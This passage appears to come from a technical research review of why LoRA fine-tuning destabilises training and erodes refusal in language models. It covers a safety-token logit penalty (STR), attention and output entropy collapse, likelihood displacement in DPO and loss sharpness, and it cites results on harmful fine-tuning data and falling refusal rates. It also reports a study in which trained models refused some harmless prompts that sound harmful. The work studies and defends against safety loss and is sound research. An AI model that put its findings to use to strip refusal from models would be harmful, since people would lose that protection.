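These remedies are now routine in pretraining. *Motif 3* (2026) used QK-Clip, and *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists QK-Norm among the features of MiniMax-M2. QK-Norm is also in a 30-billion-parameter research model that Sebastian Raschka added to his *LLM Architecture Gallery* in November 2026.

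### Whether a penalty on output logits can reach attention

The STR penalty contains no attention logits, so it can influence them only through its gradients with respect to W_Q and W_K. This path exists because the recipe in *DoRA* applies LoRA updates to both matrices. The penalty's gradient flows back from the safety tokens' output logits through the layers above each head and adds a term to the gradient at that head's attention logits.

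This path is a poor way to control attention growth. If a head's logits grow without moving the three safety tokens' output logits, the penalty does not counteract the growth. If those output logits do move, training can restore them by adjusting value or feed-forward weights instead of W_Q and W_K. Once a head has saturated, almost no gradient from either cross-entropy or the penalty passes through its softmax, so at best STR could prevent a collapse but not easily reverse one.

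Restraining the output might even sharpen attention. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the query-key weights and the weights that write a head's output have separate learning rates. When the output weights learn more slowly, the query-key weights grow larger to compensate, and attention becomes more concentrated. The theorem doesn't apply directly to STR, which doesn't slow the output weights in that way, but it shows that constraining outputs doesn't necessarily make attention less concentrated.

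### What happens to attention during fine-tuning

Attention logits grew very little in the closest available measurement. In *Muon-RT*, Das, Verma and Mishra (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers with guidance from a slowly updated copy of itself. They measured the largest attention logit in every head on 24 prompts. The overall maximum stayed within 1% of the starting model's, the logits in the largest heads grew by at most 13–20%, and the size of the query and key weights changed by less than 0.05%. The results held for both Muon and the standard AdamW optimizer.

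That maximum was already about 4,800 before fine-tuning, and 26 to 28 heads exceeded Kimi K2's threshold of 100. Das and colleagues attribute this to constant terms that Qwen adds to its queries and keys, in heads that usually put most of their attention on one token. This pattern, called an "attention sink", is normal, so a huge logit or a low entropy doesn't prove that a model is failing. A useful measurement has to compare each head with its own starting value.

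One of their results fits poorly with the conclusion that attention growth doesn't matter here. Adding a version of QK-Clip to Muon raised accuracy on a tool-use task from 69.1% to 73.2%, although the logits had hardly grown. Chance may explain some of the gain, especially since adding it to their own optimizer lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 66.0%. They attribute that drop to a mismatch between the clipped model and its unclipped copy.

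Self-distillation is also gentler than the training Bach and Tran used. It is designed to limit forgetting, and these runs lasted at most 252 steps, compared with about 2,800 for Commonsense-15k with the *DoRA* recipe. None of the measured runs had collapsed, so these measurements don't rule out attention growth in a run that did collapse.

The few observations from LoRA runs don't show entropy collapse either. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) tracked a model's attention to the words of a test sentence. After 100 steps of LoRA training, attention had moved towards the informative words, but after 20,000 steps it had spread out more evenly, the opposite of entropy collapse, and performance had declined. The model was learning to represent sentences, though, not to answer questions. *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning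 of Large Language Models* (2026) found that entanglement entropy, a quantity borrowed from quantum physics, barely changed in six attention heads during LoRA training. But this quantity describes the structure of the whole attention matrix, not how concentrated each row is.

Fine-tuning can also cause damage by weakening an attention sink. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) derives how much an update of a given size can reduce a sink's lead over other tokens. Anyone monitoring attention entropy would have to check for increases as well as decreases.

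Plain LoRA struggles at rank 32 on tasks with more than two options. Attention might be the cause, since the model has to match each option's text to its label, but changes in the feed-forward layers or a learned bias toward certain labels could also explain the failure.

### Whether attention entropy affects refusal

Attention contributes to refusal. Across 18 pairs of pretrained and safety-trained models, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that attention layers carry signals about whether a prompt is harmful, especially early in the network, while the feed-forward layers mainly produce the refusal. Changing the attention output shifted the model's tendency to refuse, but much less when the feed-forward outputs were restored to their original values. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of reasoning models, scored individual attention heads and found that some promote refusal and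 others suppress it.

If fine-tuning saturated the attention heads involved in refusal, the model might miss the words that make a request harmful. Both papers measure what the heads contribute, but not how concentrated their attention is. No published experiment appears to connect attention entropy with refusal. *Safety Instincts* (2025) associates refusal with low entropy, but in the next-token distribution.

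Attention entropy collapse therefore seems unlikely to explain both of STR's benefits. There is good evidence that it causes failures in pretraining, but the penalty affects it only indirectly, the best fine-tuning measurement shows almost no growth in attention logits, and the effect of collapse on refusal is unknown.

### A test for attention collapse

Researchers could test for logit growth and entropy collapse by measuring each head's attention entropy and largest attention logit on a fixed set of commonsense questions and harmful prompts, and comparing both with the starting model. They could record these about every 50 steps for plain LoRA at ranks 16 and 32 and for STR at rank 32. If attention is responsible for the drop in accuracy, entropy should fall in some heads of the plain rank-32 model before accuracy does, and stay close to its original level in the other two models. Recording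 the largest logits takes little extra computation, since the *Motif 3* team obtained them from values that its attention software already computes.

A matching fall in entropy would not prove causation. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning changes attention across many layers, while the components that matter for the task are concentrated in a few. The next step would be to repeat the plain rank-32 run with a clip that keeps each head's maximum attention logit near its original value, and to test refusal with the same clip after training on Alpaca, where plain LoRA did lose refusal. If the clip restored accuracy but not refusal, attention growth could explain only the stability benefit.

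## Collapse of the output distribution during fine-tuning

The softmax at a model's output can concentrate just as the one in attention can. In output entropy collapse, nearly all the next-token probability ends up on very few tokens. The toy example's original probabilities have an entropy of 0.83, measured the same way as for attention weights. Output entropy collapse is a more natural candidate for a shared mechanism than attention collapse, because the output distribution directly determines whether a model refuses.

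### How a step on one text changes predictions on another

Training on one token changes the probabilities of all the others, and not only on the training text. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this effect into three factors. After a step with learning rate η on a text x, the log-probabilities at a position in another text x′ change by

Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

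G(x) is the prediction error on the training text, which for cross-entropy is the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities. K(x′, x) describes how similarly the model treats the two texts, and it plays the same role as the matrix K in Huang and colleagues' theory of refusal. Each entry is the dot product of the weight gradients of a token's logit at x′ and a token's logit at x. A(x′) converts the resulting logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting their probability-weighted average, so a token gains probability only if its logit change is greater than that average.

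Suppose the toy example's step toward "Sure" happens on a recipe, and a harmful prompt has logits of 5 for "I", 3 for "Sure" and 1 for "The". If K is half the identity matrix, the logits on the harmful prompt move half as far as those on the recipe. Its probability for "I" then drops from 0.87 to 0.77, and its probability for "Sure" rises from 0.12 to 0.21.

Similarity between prompts can also spread refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals as the answers. The two larger models learned to refuse over 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The overall size of K between the two kinds of prompt was high and barely changed during training. By the same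 logic, teaching a model to answer harmless prompts that sound harmful could weaken its refusal of harmful ones. But the size of K alone can't predict this, because it doesn't show which tokens become more likely.

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on six small models. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples and regularly measured the probability of several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. The trained answers became more likely throughout. Rephrased versions, which the models never trained on, became more likely at first and then less likely. The decomposition explains the reversal. Early in training, a large prediction error raises the probability of similar answers along with that of the trained one. As the error shrinks, this effect fades, and training keeps shifting probability from all other outputs to the trained answer.

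### The squeezing effect

Some training methods lower the probability of selected tokens as well as raising that of others. The simplest way to lower the probability of an unwanted token y is to reverse the sign of its cross-entropy gradient. If the logits can move independently, a step of size η lowers the logit of y by η(1 − p_y) and raises every other logit by ηpᵢ, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

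Because a token needs an above-average logit change to gain probability, for small steps token i gains only if

pᵢ > Σⱼ pⱼ² − p_y

The sum Σⱼ pⱼ² is large when the distribution is concentrated. If y is also unlikely, subtracting p_y hardly lowers the threshold, and only the dominant token can exceed it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove that, in this setting, y always loses probability and the most likely other token always gains it. The table shows one step with η = 1 on the toy example.

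| | Original | After pushing down "The" | After pushing down "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I" | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.537 |
| Probability of "Sure" | 0.245 | 0.190 | 0.352 |
| Probability of "The" | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Pushing down the unlikely "The" also reduces the probability of "Sure" by about a fifth, although the step did not target "Sure". Pushing down the likely "I" shifts probability to both alternatives and raises the entropy.

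Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses reversed gradients. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss is

−log σ(β log[p(y⁺)/p⁰(y⁺)] − β log[p(y⁻)/p⁰(y⁻)])

where p⁰ is the probability before preference training and β sets the strength. Only the gap between the two answers matters. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

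In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, almost every answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. They found that the lost probability had moved to the tokens that were already most likely. The summed log-probability of the model's top token at each position of the preferred answers rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. Supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the answers it trained on only from −130 to −90.

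They also tested a remedy. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would no longer be lowering the probability of already unlikely text. This made the model slightly worse before DPO. But after four passes of DPO, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose its answers over the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 60% of the time. The squeezing effect therefore seems to reduce answer quality, at least in a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

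### Refusal training that reduced refusal

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that preference training can damage safety. The probability of preferred answers can fall even as the preference loss improves, which they call likelihood displacement. This is harmless if the probability moves to answers with a similar meaning, but sometimes it moves to answers with a different meaning.

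In the first experiments, models were trained on one prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", moved some of its probability to "No" and "Never".

Training a model with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of the output embeddings. Suppose each word's embedding is a single number, 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes", and a word's logit is this number times the hidden state. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction 1 − 2, which is negative. If the hidden state moves by −0.5, the logits of "Never" and "No" fall by 1 and 0.5, while that of "Yes" rises by 0.5. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions,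 and training can also adjust the output matrix to favour "No" directly. With LoRA, usually only the hidden state can change.

Razin and colleagues then tried to strengthen refusal in two safety-trained models. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a refusal counted as better than a non-refusal. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to favor one refusal over another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

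To find the examples responsible, they derived a similarity score from the hidden states h that the model computes along each answer:

(Σ h⁺) · (Σ h⁻) − ‖Σ h⁺‖²

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. Across subsets of a general preference dataset, the probability of the preferred answers always fell more when the score was higher. The amount of text the two answers shared did not predict the fall.

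When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of refusal examples with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Training on less data can't fully explain this, since that alone should have left the rates near where they started. Adding a cross-entropy term for the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less.

This is the clearest known case of a training fault and a safety failure with one cause. Training makes the preferred answers less likely, and here those answers are mostly refusals. Choosing data that should avoid this displacement also prevents the loss of refusal. But the case doesn't represent every kind of instability, because the DPO loss fell as it should. It also depends on training data made up of refusals, whereas most of Bach and Tran's experiments used harmless data.

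#### Squeezing and displacement may not be the same thing

The refusal results suggest that the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement are different phenomena, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) treats them as the same. Squeezing moves probability to the output that is already most likely, which for these models was usually a refusal, so squeezing alone should have made them refuse more. Squeezing is also weakest when the rejected text is fairly likely, as it probably was here, because the models had written both answers themselves. The embedding account fits the results better because it allows probability to move to an answer with the opposite meaning.

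Luo and colleagues trace squeezing to the curvature of the loss in logit space. They show that a reversed gradient enlarges the prediction error fastest in the directions where the curvature is greatest. Their remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimization, which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Their version, logits-SAM, moves only the output matrix, so it adds just 2–3% to the training time. On a summarization task, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against its fine-tuned predecessor from 84.2% to 89.6%. Moving the matrix 100 times as far lowered the win rate to 81.6%.

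They also repeated the refusal experiment on Gemma-2B-IT. The table gives refusal rates. "Filtered data" is the half of the examples with the better similarity scores.

| Method | Training prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered data | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Filtered data and logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

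Plain DPO lost only 3.5 points on the training prompts here, compared with almost 26 in the original experiment, so logits-SAM had little damage to prevent. The held-out rates are all consistent with a set of 65 prompts, which would mean that plain DPO lost one prompt and logits-SAM beat it by three. The results for logits-SAM combined with filtering are more convincing, because the combination beat filtering alone by six held-out prompts and by nearly nine points on the training prompts. But Luo and colleagues measured answer quality and refusal in different models, so, like Bach and Tran, they haven't shown both benefits in one model.

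### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Falling output entropy is a familiar problem there. For small logit changes, the entropy changes by

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log pᵢ, Δzᵢ)

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. The model samples likely tokens more often, so on average a token's logit changes by ηpᵢ times its advantage, which is its expected score minus the overall average. Entropy therefore falls when the likely tokens also have the better scores, as they increasingly do in a model that is learning. In GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt, this can end the learning. If all the answers are the same, so are their scores, and there is nothing left to reinforce.

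GRPO also lowers the probability of below-average answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the decomposition to this case and describes "lazy likelihood displacement", in which correct answers gain little probability or lose some. A wrong answer can share many sound steps with a correct one, so penalizing all of its tokens also holds down the correct answer's probability. Ren's remedy identifies the tokens that cause this and penalizes them less. It improved the average mathematics scores of several Qwen2.5 models, but the test did not include refusal.

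### Collapse in ordinary supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, which Bach and Tran used, has no reversed gradients. Its gradient lowers the logit of every token except the correct one, in proportion to each token's own probability, so the most likely alternative falls most. In the toy example's step toward "Sure", the probability of "I" fell from 0.665 to 0.362, while that of "The" fell from 0.090 to 0.087. Among the alternatives, this is the opposite of squeezing. On a harmful prompt, the most likely alternative to a compliant opening is typically a refusal, so supervised fine-tuning can weaken refusal without any squeezing.

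Fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy can still reduce entropy by concentrating probability on the correct token. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this eliminates reasonable alternatives. In the starting models' own solutions to mathematics problems, it took tokens to which the starting model gave a probability of at least 5% and counted those that fell below 0.1% after fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset. Between 3.7% and 13.3% of these tokens were eliminated, so the effect is real, but most of the alternatives survived.

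LP-SFT takes the starting model's ten most likely tokens at each position, removes the correct one, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It then penalizes the KL divergence between the starting and current models' rescaled probabilities for these tokens. The penalty doesn't limit how much probability the correct token can gain, but it discourages changes in the relative probabilities of the alternatives. With LP-SFT, the elimination rate dropped to between 0.8% and 1.8%.

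The table gives results for Qwen3-14B after the same fine-tuning. DFT, one of the baselines, weights each token's loss by its predicted probability. It eliminated about 70% of the alternatives.

| Method | Competition mathematics, one attempt | Any of 16 attempts correct | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45.2% | 81.0% | 79.1% |
| DFT | 40.3% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| LP-SFT | 54.7% | 87.6% | 80.5% |

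DFT's large loss of alternatives lowered scores by 21 points when the model had 16 attempts, but by only five with one attempt and about one on multiple-choice questions. Output collapse seems to reduce the variety of a model's answers far more than its ability to pick a correct option. LP-SFT's gains depend on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, its average score was less than one point above cross-entropy's, and it did worse on mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models' alternatives are more worth preserving.

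Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* that a smoother form of supervised fine-tuning also keeps entropy higher in a model that describes images. They say that their extra term stops wrong answers from becoming too unlikely, but the formula as written penalizes the model when wrong answers are too likely. Unless this is a misprint, the higher entropy must have some other cause.

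### Whether STR could prevent a collapse

STR could in principle counteract squeezing by stopping the logits of a few unlikely tokens from falling, but it had little to counteract in the commonsense experiments. The training answers name an option, so "I" and "cannot" should be very unlikely at most positions, and cross-entropy pushes unlikely tokens down only weakly. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the earlier formula p/(2λ) gives a logit drop of 0.005 at the λ of 0.1 that Bach and Tran used. Any larger fall would have to come through the shared weights.

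Holding these logits in place wouldn't stop a collapse anyway, because STR still lets the correct token's logit rise. LP-SFT also allows this by design, but it preserves the relative probabilities of the plausible alternatives at each position. STR preserves them only for the same three words at every position.

Plain LoRA's failure at rank 32 also does not look much like an output collapse. If the model had chosen the same label for every question, it would have scored around 50% on PIQA, which has two options per question, but it scored 75.7%. Its 27.7% on HellaSwag is close to guessing, so a collapse limited to some tasks remains possible. Counting how often the model chose each label would show whether this happened.

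STR can act more directly on harmful training data, where the refusal words start out likely. On PureBad's 100 harmful examples, plain LoRA raised Llama-2's harmful response rate from 0% to 62.3%, while constraining "I" or "cannot" kept it at 0%. For Llama-3, plain LoRA raised the rate from 12.7% to 47.3%, but the rate was 13.5% with "I" constrained, 7.7% with "cannot" and 4.0% with both. The last two rates are below the starting model's, so in those cases STR reduced harmful responses as well as preventing an increase.

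That doesn't make it a defence against entropy collapse, because losing refusal can raise entropy. A safety-trained model's first-token distribution on a harmful prompt is already concentrated on a few refusal openings. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 99.75% of the time, the entropy is 0.02, and it rises to 0.69 if fine-tuning makes the refusing and compliant openings equally likely. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* similarly treats a wider spread of probability among the safety tokens as a sign that refusal has become less certain. Entropy collapse on the training task and loss of refusal can therefore occur in the same run, with entropy falling on the training prompts and rising on harmful ones.

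STR might help more in preference training. When two refusals both begin with "I", DPO's gradients for that first token cancel, so its probability can change as training on the later tokens alters the shared weights. STR would hold that token's logit directly. Adding STR to Razin and colleagues' experiment would show whether it maintains both the refusal rate and the probability of the preferred answers. If only the refusal rate improved, STR would be protecting the opening words without correcting the displacement.

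## Sharpness of the loss and the region where refusal survives

A more basic explanation for plain LoRA's collapse at rank 32 may be that its steps were too large for the curvature of the loss. Curvature is an attractive candidate for a shared mechanism because researchers have used it to explain both why training runs diverge and why models stop refusing harmful requests.

### The limit on the step size

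Suppose a model has one weight w and a loss of ½hw², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so one step of gradient descent turns w into

w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires a learning rate η below 2/h. With h = 10, the limit is 0.2. At a rate of 0.19, the weight overshoots the minimum on every step but ends up 10% closer each time. At 0.21, it ends up 10% further away each time, and the loss grows without bound.

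With many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. Along each eigenvector of this matrix, a quadratic loss behaves like the one-weight case, with the eigenvalue in place of h. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate for the whole model, because training diverges along at least one direction when the rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness.

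Adam changes the limit in two ways. It divides each weight's gradient by a measure of its recent size, so the relevant curvature is that of the rescaled weights, called the preconditioned sharpness. A weight with a curvature of 10 and typical gradients of 0.001 has a preconditioned curvature of 10,000. Adam also averages recent gradients. An overshooting weight's gradient changes sign at every step, so averaging cancels much of it. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the resulting limit on the preconditioned sharpness as

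(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ is the weight on past gradients. With the common value of 0.9, this is 38/η.

Papers use "sharpness" for the largest eigenvalue of either the Hessian or the preconditioned Hessian. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), for example, defines it to cover both. Under Adam, the preconditioned sharpness can stay at its limit while the ordinary sharpness keeps rising.

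### Networks that train at the limit

The loss of a neural network isn't quadratic, and training can continue after the sharpness reaches the limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η. The weights then oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, but training neither diverges nor stalls, and the sharpness hovers around the limit. This regime is known as the edge of stability. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports the same behaviour in eight adaptive methods, with the preconditioned sharpness settling at 38/η.

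Both studies computed gradients on the full dataset. According to earlier work reviewed in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the relevant quantity for gradient descent with small random batches is the curvature along the batches' own gradients.

The edge of stability makes it hard to tell cause from effect. A high learning rate can destabilize a sharp model, but it can also keep the model from becoming sharp. If an STR run turned out flatter than a plain LoRA run, its smoother training could have caused the difference.

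Measuring the sharpness of a large model takes a lot of compute, so most studies have used networks with around 10 million parameters. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead measure critical sharpness, which takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. They take the update that the optimizer is about to make, double or halve its size until they have bracketed the point where the loss starts to rise, and then narrow the bracket. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by the learning rate at that point. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell early in pretraining and then rose for the rest of training.

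The critical learning rate can be much higher than the classical limit. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the rate reached up to 20 times that limit before the loss rose. One reason is that an update rarely points exactly along the steepest direction. Knowing a LoRA run's sharpness would therefore not be enough to predict whether the run collapses.

### What a logit penalty does to sharpness

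Bach and Tran say that preserving the safety tokens' logits stabilizes learning. If it did so by reducing sharpness, a learning rate that was too high for plain LoRA could be safe with STR. However, a squared penalty can't reduce sharpness directly. Its Hessian with respect to the weights is

2λ Σₛ [∇zₛ∇zₛᵀ + (zₛ − zₛ⁰)∇²zₛ]

The first part has a curvature of 2λ Σₛ (∇zₛ · v)² along any direction v, which is never negative. The second part is zero at the start of fine-tuning, when every zₛ equals zₛ⁰, and whenever the logits depend linearly on the weights. In those cases, the penalty can't reduce the curvature in any direction, so it can't lower the largest eigenvalue. Later in training, the second part can have either sign, but it stays small as long as the safety logits stay near their original values.

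For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and a task loss of ½(10u² + v²). The table shows the effect of adding a penalty with λ = 1 on a safety token's logit.

| What the safety logit depends on | Hessian of the total loss | Sharpness | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | [10, 0; 0, 1] | 10 | 0.200 |
| v | [10, 0; 0, 3] | 10 | 0.200 |
| u | [12, 0; 0, 1] | 12 | 0.167 |
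| u + v | [12, 2; 2, 3] | 12.4 | 0.161 |

The penalty either leaves the limit unchanged or lowers it.

The added curvature is also large in logit space. Cross-entropy's curvature there is at most 0.5 in any direction, while STR adds 2λ for each safety token. That is 0.2 on the commonsense tasks, where λ was 0.1, and 2 or 4 in the experiments where λ was 1 or 2.

STR can therefore reduce sharpness only by leading training to different weights, and even that may not raise the step-size limit. Suppose a logit is the product of two weights, a and b, much as LoRA's update is the product of B and A. The task loss is ½(ab − 4)², and training ends at a = b = 2, where the sharpness is 8. Now add a penalty of ½(ab)², which pulls the logit towards zero. Training ends at a = b = √2 instead. The task loss has a sharpness of only 2 there, but the total loss still has a sharpness of 8. Gradient descent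 follows the total loss, so the largest stable step near the solution is unchanged. In a language model, the penalty applies mostly to logits that the task doesn't need to change, so it could raise or lower the step-size limit.

*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) found that L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared weights, made the final weights sharper in logistic regression and several kinds of neural network. Cross-entropy flattens as a model becomes confident. A token with a probability of 0.5 gives its own logit a curvature of 0.25, but at 0.99 the curvature is only about 0.01. A penalty that keeps a model from becoming confident therefore also keeps it where the loss is more curved.

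A logit penalty can also help in other ways. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) analyses a simplified classifier with a squared penalty on its logits. The penalty clusters the logits around a finite optimum, where the loss is roughly quadratic. Accuracy changed abruptly when the penalty was added but hardly depended on its strength. However, that penalty acts on the logits that determine the classifier's answer, whereas STR constrains a few words that are seldom answers to commonsense questions.

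Lee and colleagues have measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue for several LoRA variants, but no published study appears to have done so for STR.

### Sharper models forget more

Sharpness could still affect what a model retains. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each at a range of learning rates. They compared the models at equal training loss, so none had an advantage from having learned less. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the starting model.

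Measurements along individual training steps offer an explanation for this. Longer steps rotated the representations roughly in proportion to their length, but with diminishing reductions in the loss. Reaching the same loss with large steps therefore caused more total rotation than with small steps.

Rofin and colleagues then kept the fine-tuning learning rate fixed and started from different pretraining checkpoints. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Later checkpoints were sharper, and starting from one had the same effect as raising the learning rate. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, sharpness stayed flat through most of pretraining and jumped when the developers began lowering the learning rate, and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues caution that their evidence for a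 causal link is partly correlational.

The best support for curvature as a common cause is that a sharper model has both a lower step-size limit and more forgetting at a given learning rate. But the experiments behind this finding measured general ability, not refusal. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that pretraining methods meant to reduce sharpness improved the balance between learning and forgetting. It also points out that a high learning rate in pretraining can cap the largest Hessian eigenvalue without reducing the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning takes, so that eigenvalue may be the wrong measure for predicting forgetting.

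### The safety basin

Research on refusal began with a different view, in which a safety-trained model keeps refusing after small changes to its weights but abruptly stops once the changes are large enough. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added random changes to the weights of four chat models, scaling the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. It tested each altered model on 80 harmful prompts from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal keywords.

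Small changes to the weights had almost no effect on refusal, but beyond some distance it failed almost completely, in a nearly step-like transition. Peng and colleagues called the flat region a "safety basin". *AsFT* (2025) later defined it formally as the set of bounded random changes that keep attack success below a threshold. General ability, by contrast, peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. Peng and colleagues report that the unsafe models still wrote fluently, which suggests that they did not lack refusal keywords merely because they were producing nonsense.

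Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples moved the model out of the basin where refusal survives. Adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to the training data kept it in the basin, and attack success stayed near zero.

They also proposed a score, VISAGE, for the average safety within the surrounding region. Llama-2 scored 85.3, and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another. After training on ten harmful examples, attack success on the full set of 520 prompts was 85.2% for Llama-2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. The model with the higher VISAGE score was slightly more resistant, but both had lost most of their refusals, so a larger basin offered little protection.

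#### Why a flat basin can have steep walls

The refusal rate can fall suddenly even when the relative logits change smoothly, so the drop doesn't require a sharply curved loss. Peng and colleagues made the drop steeper by always choosing the most likely token, because the model then keeps refusing until another token becomes more likely than the refusing one.

The same effect could explain a result from Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked its movement along "danger directions", found by training the model on harmful data. Early in the run, the model moved quickly along these directions, but its safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed while the score dropped below 1.0. Wang and colleagues see this as consistent with a safety basin. The same pattern would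 also be expected if the refusal openings started with a large lead that gradually ran out.

Random changes can also miss the directions that affect refusal. Suppose refusal depends on ten directions in a model with 7 billion weights. A random change has only about 0.004% of its length in those directions, so it would have to be roughly 26,000 times as long as a change made entirely within them to move the model equally far along them. The basin could therefore look wide in random directions and still be very narrow in a few others.

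### The theory of alignment collapse

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that safety depends on a few sharply curved directions. Their theory explains how fine-tuning could reach these directions even if it initially moves at right angles to them.

They assume that the starting model is already optimal for refusal, so a small change Δθ in the weights raises the loss on refusals by about

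½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer. Under their assumption, F equals the Hessian of the refusal loss. If a few eigenvalues of F are large and the rest are close to zero, only movement along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues does much damage to refusal.

After training for a time t (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), the weights have moved by about

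−tg + ½t²Hg

where g and H are now the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start. If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. But H can turn part of g towards those directions, and the second term then carries the model into them at a rate proportional to t². Because the damage grows with the square of the distance, it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

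A small example shows which part of H matters. Suppose the fine-tuning loss has the Hessian H = [10, 3; 3, 1] and an initial gradient g = (1, 0), and refusal depends only on the second weight, with a curvature of 100. By t = 0.1, the second weight has moved by ½ × 0.01 × 3 = 0.015, and the refusal loss has risen by about 0.011. By t = 0.2, the refusal loss has risen by 0.18. This damage comes from the 3 that links the two weights, and the 10 along the first weight contributes nothing. If the gradient pointed exactly along the sharpest direction of H, Hg would point the same way and the path wouldn't bend towards the sensitive directions.

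Springer and colleagues combine these steps into a lower bound on the damage, proportional to λγ²t⁴, where λ is the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions (not STR's penalty strength) and γ measures the bending. But their formal definition of γ already includes the curvature of F, and their two theorems together give γ²t⁴/8, without the extra λ. Either way, the bound grows with t⁴. It applies only early in training, for gradient descent with very small steps. If the gradient points partly into the sensitive directions from the start, the damage grows with t² instead.

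#### What the experiments tested

The experiments tested parts of this theory but not the t⁴ rate. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers to prompts in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some concentration was inevitable because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

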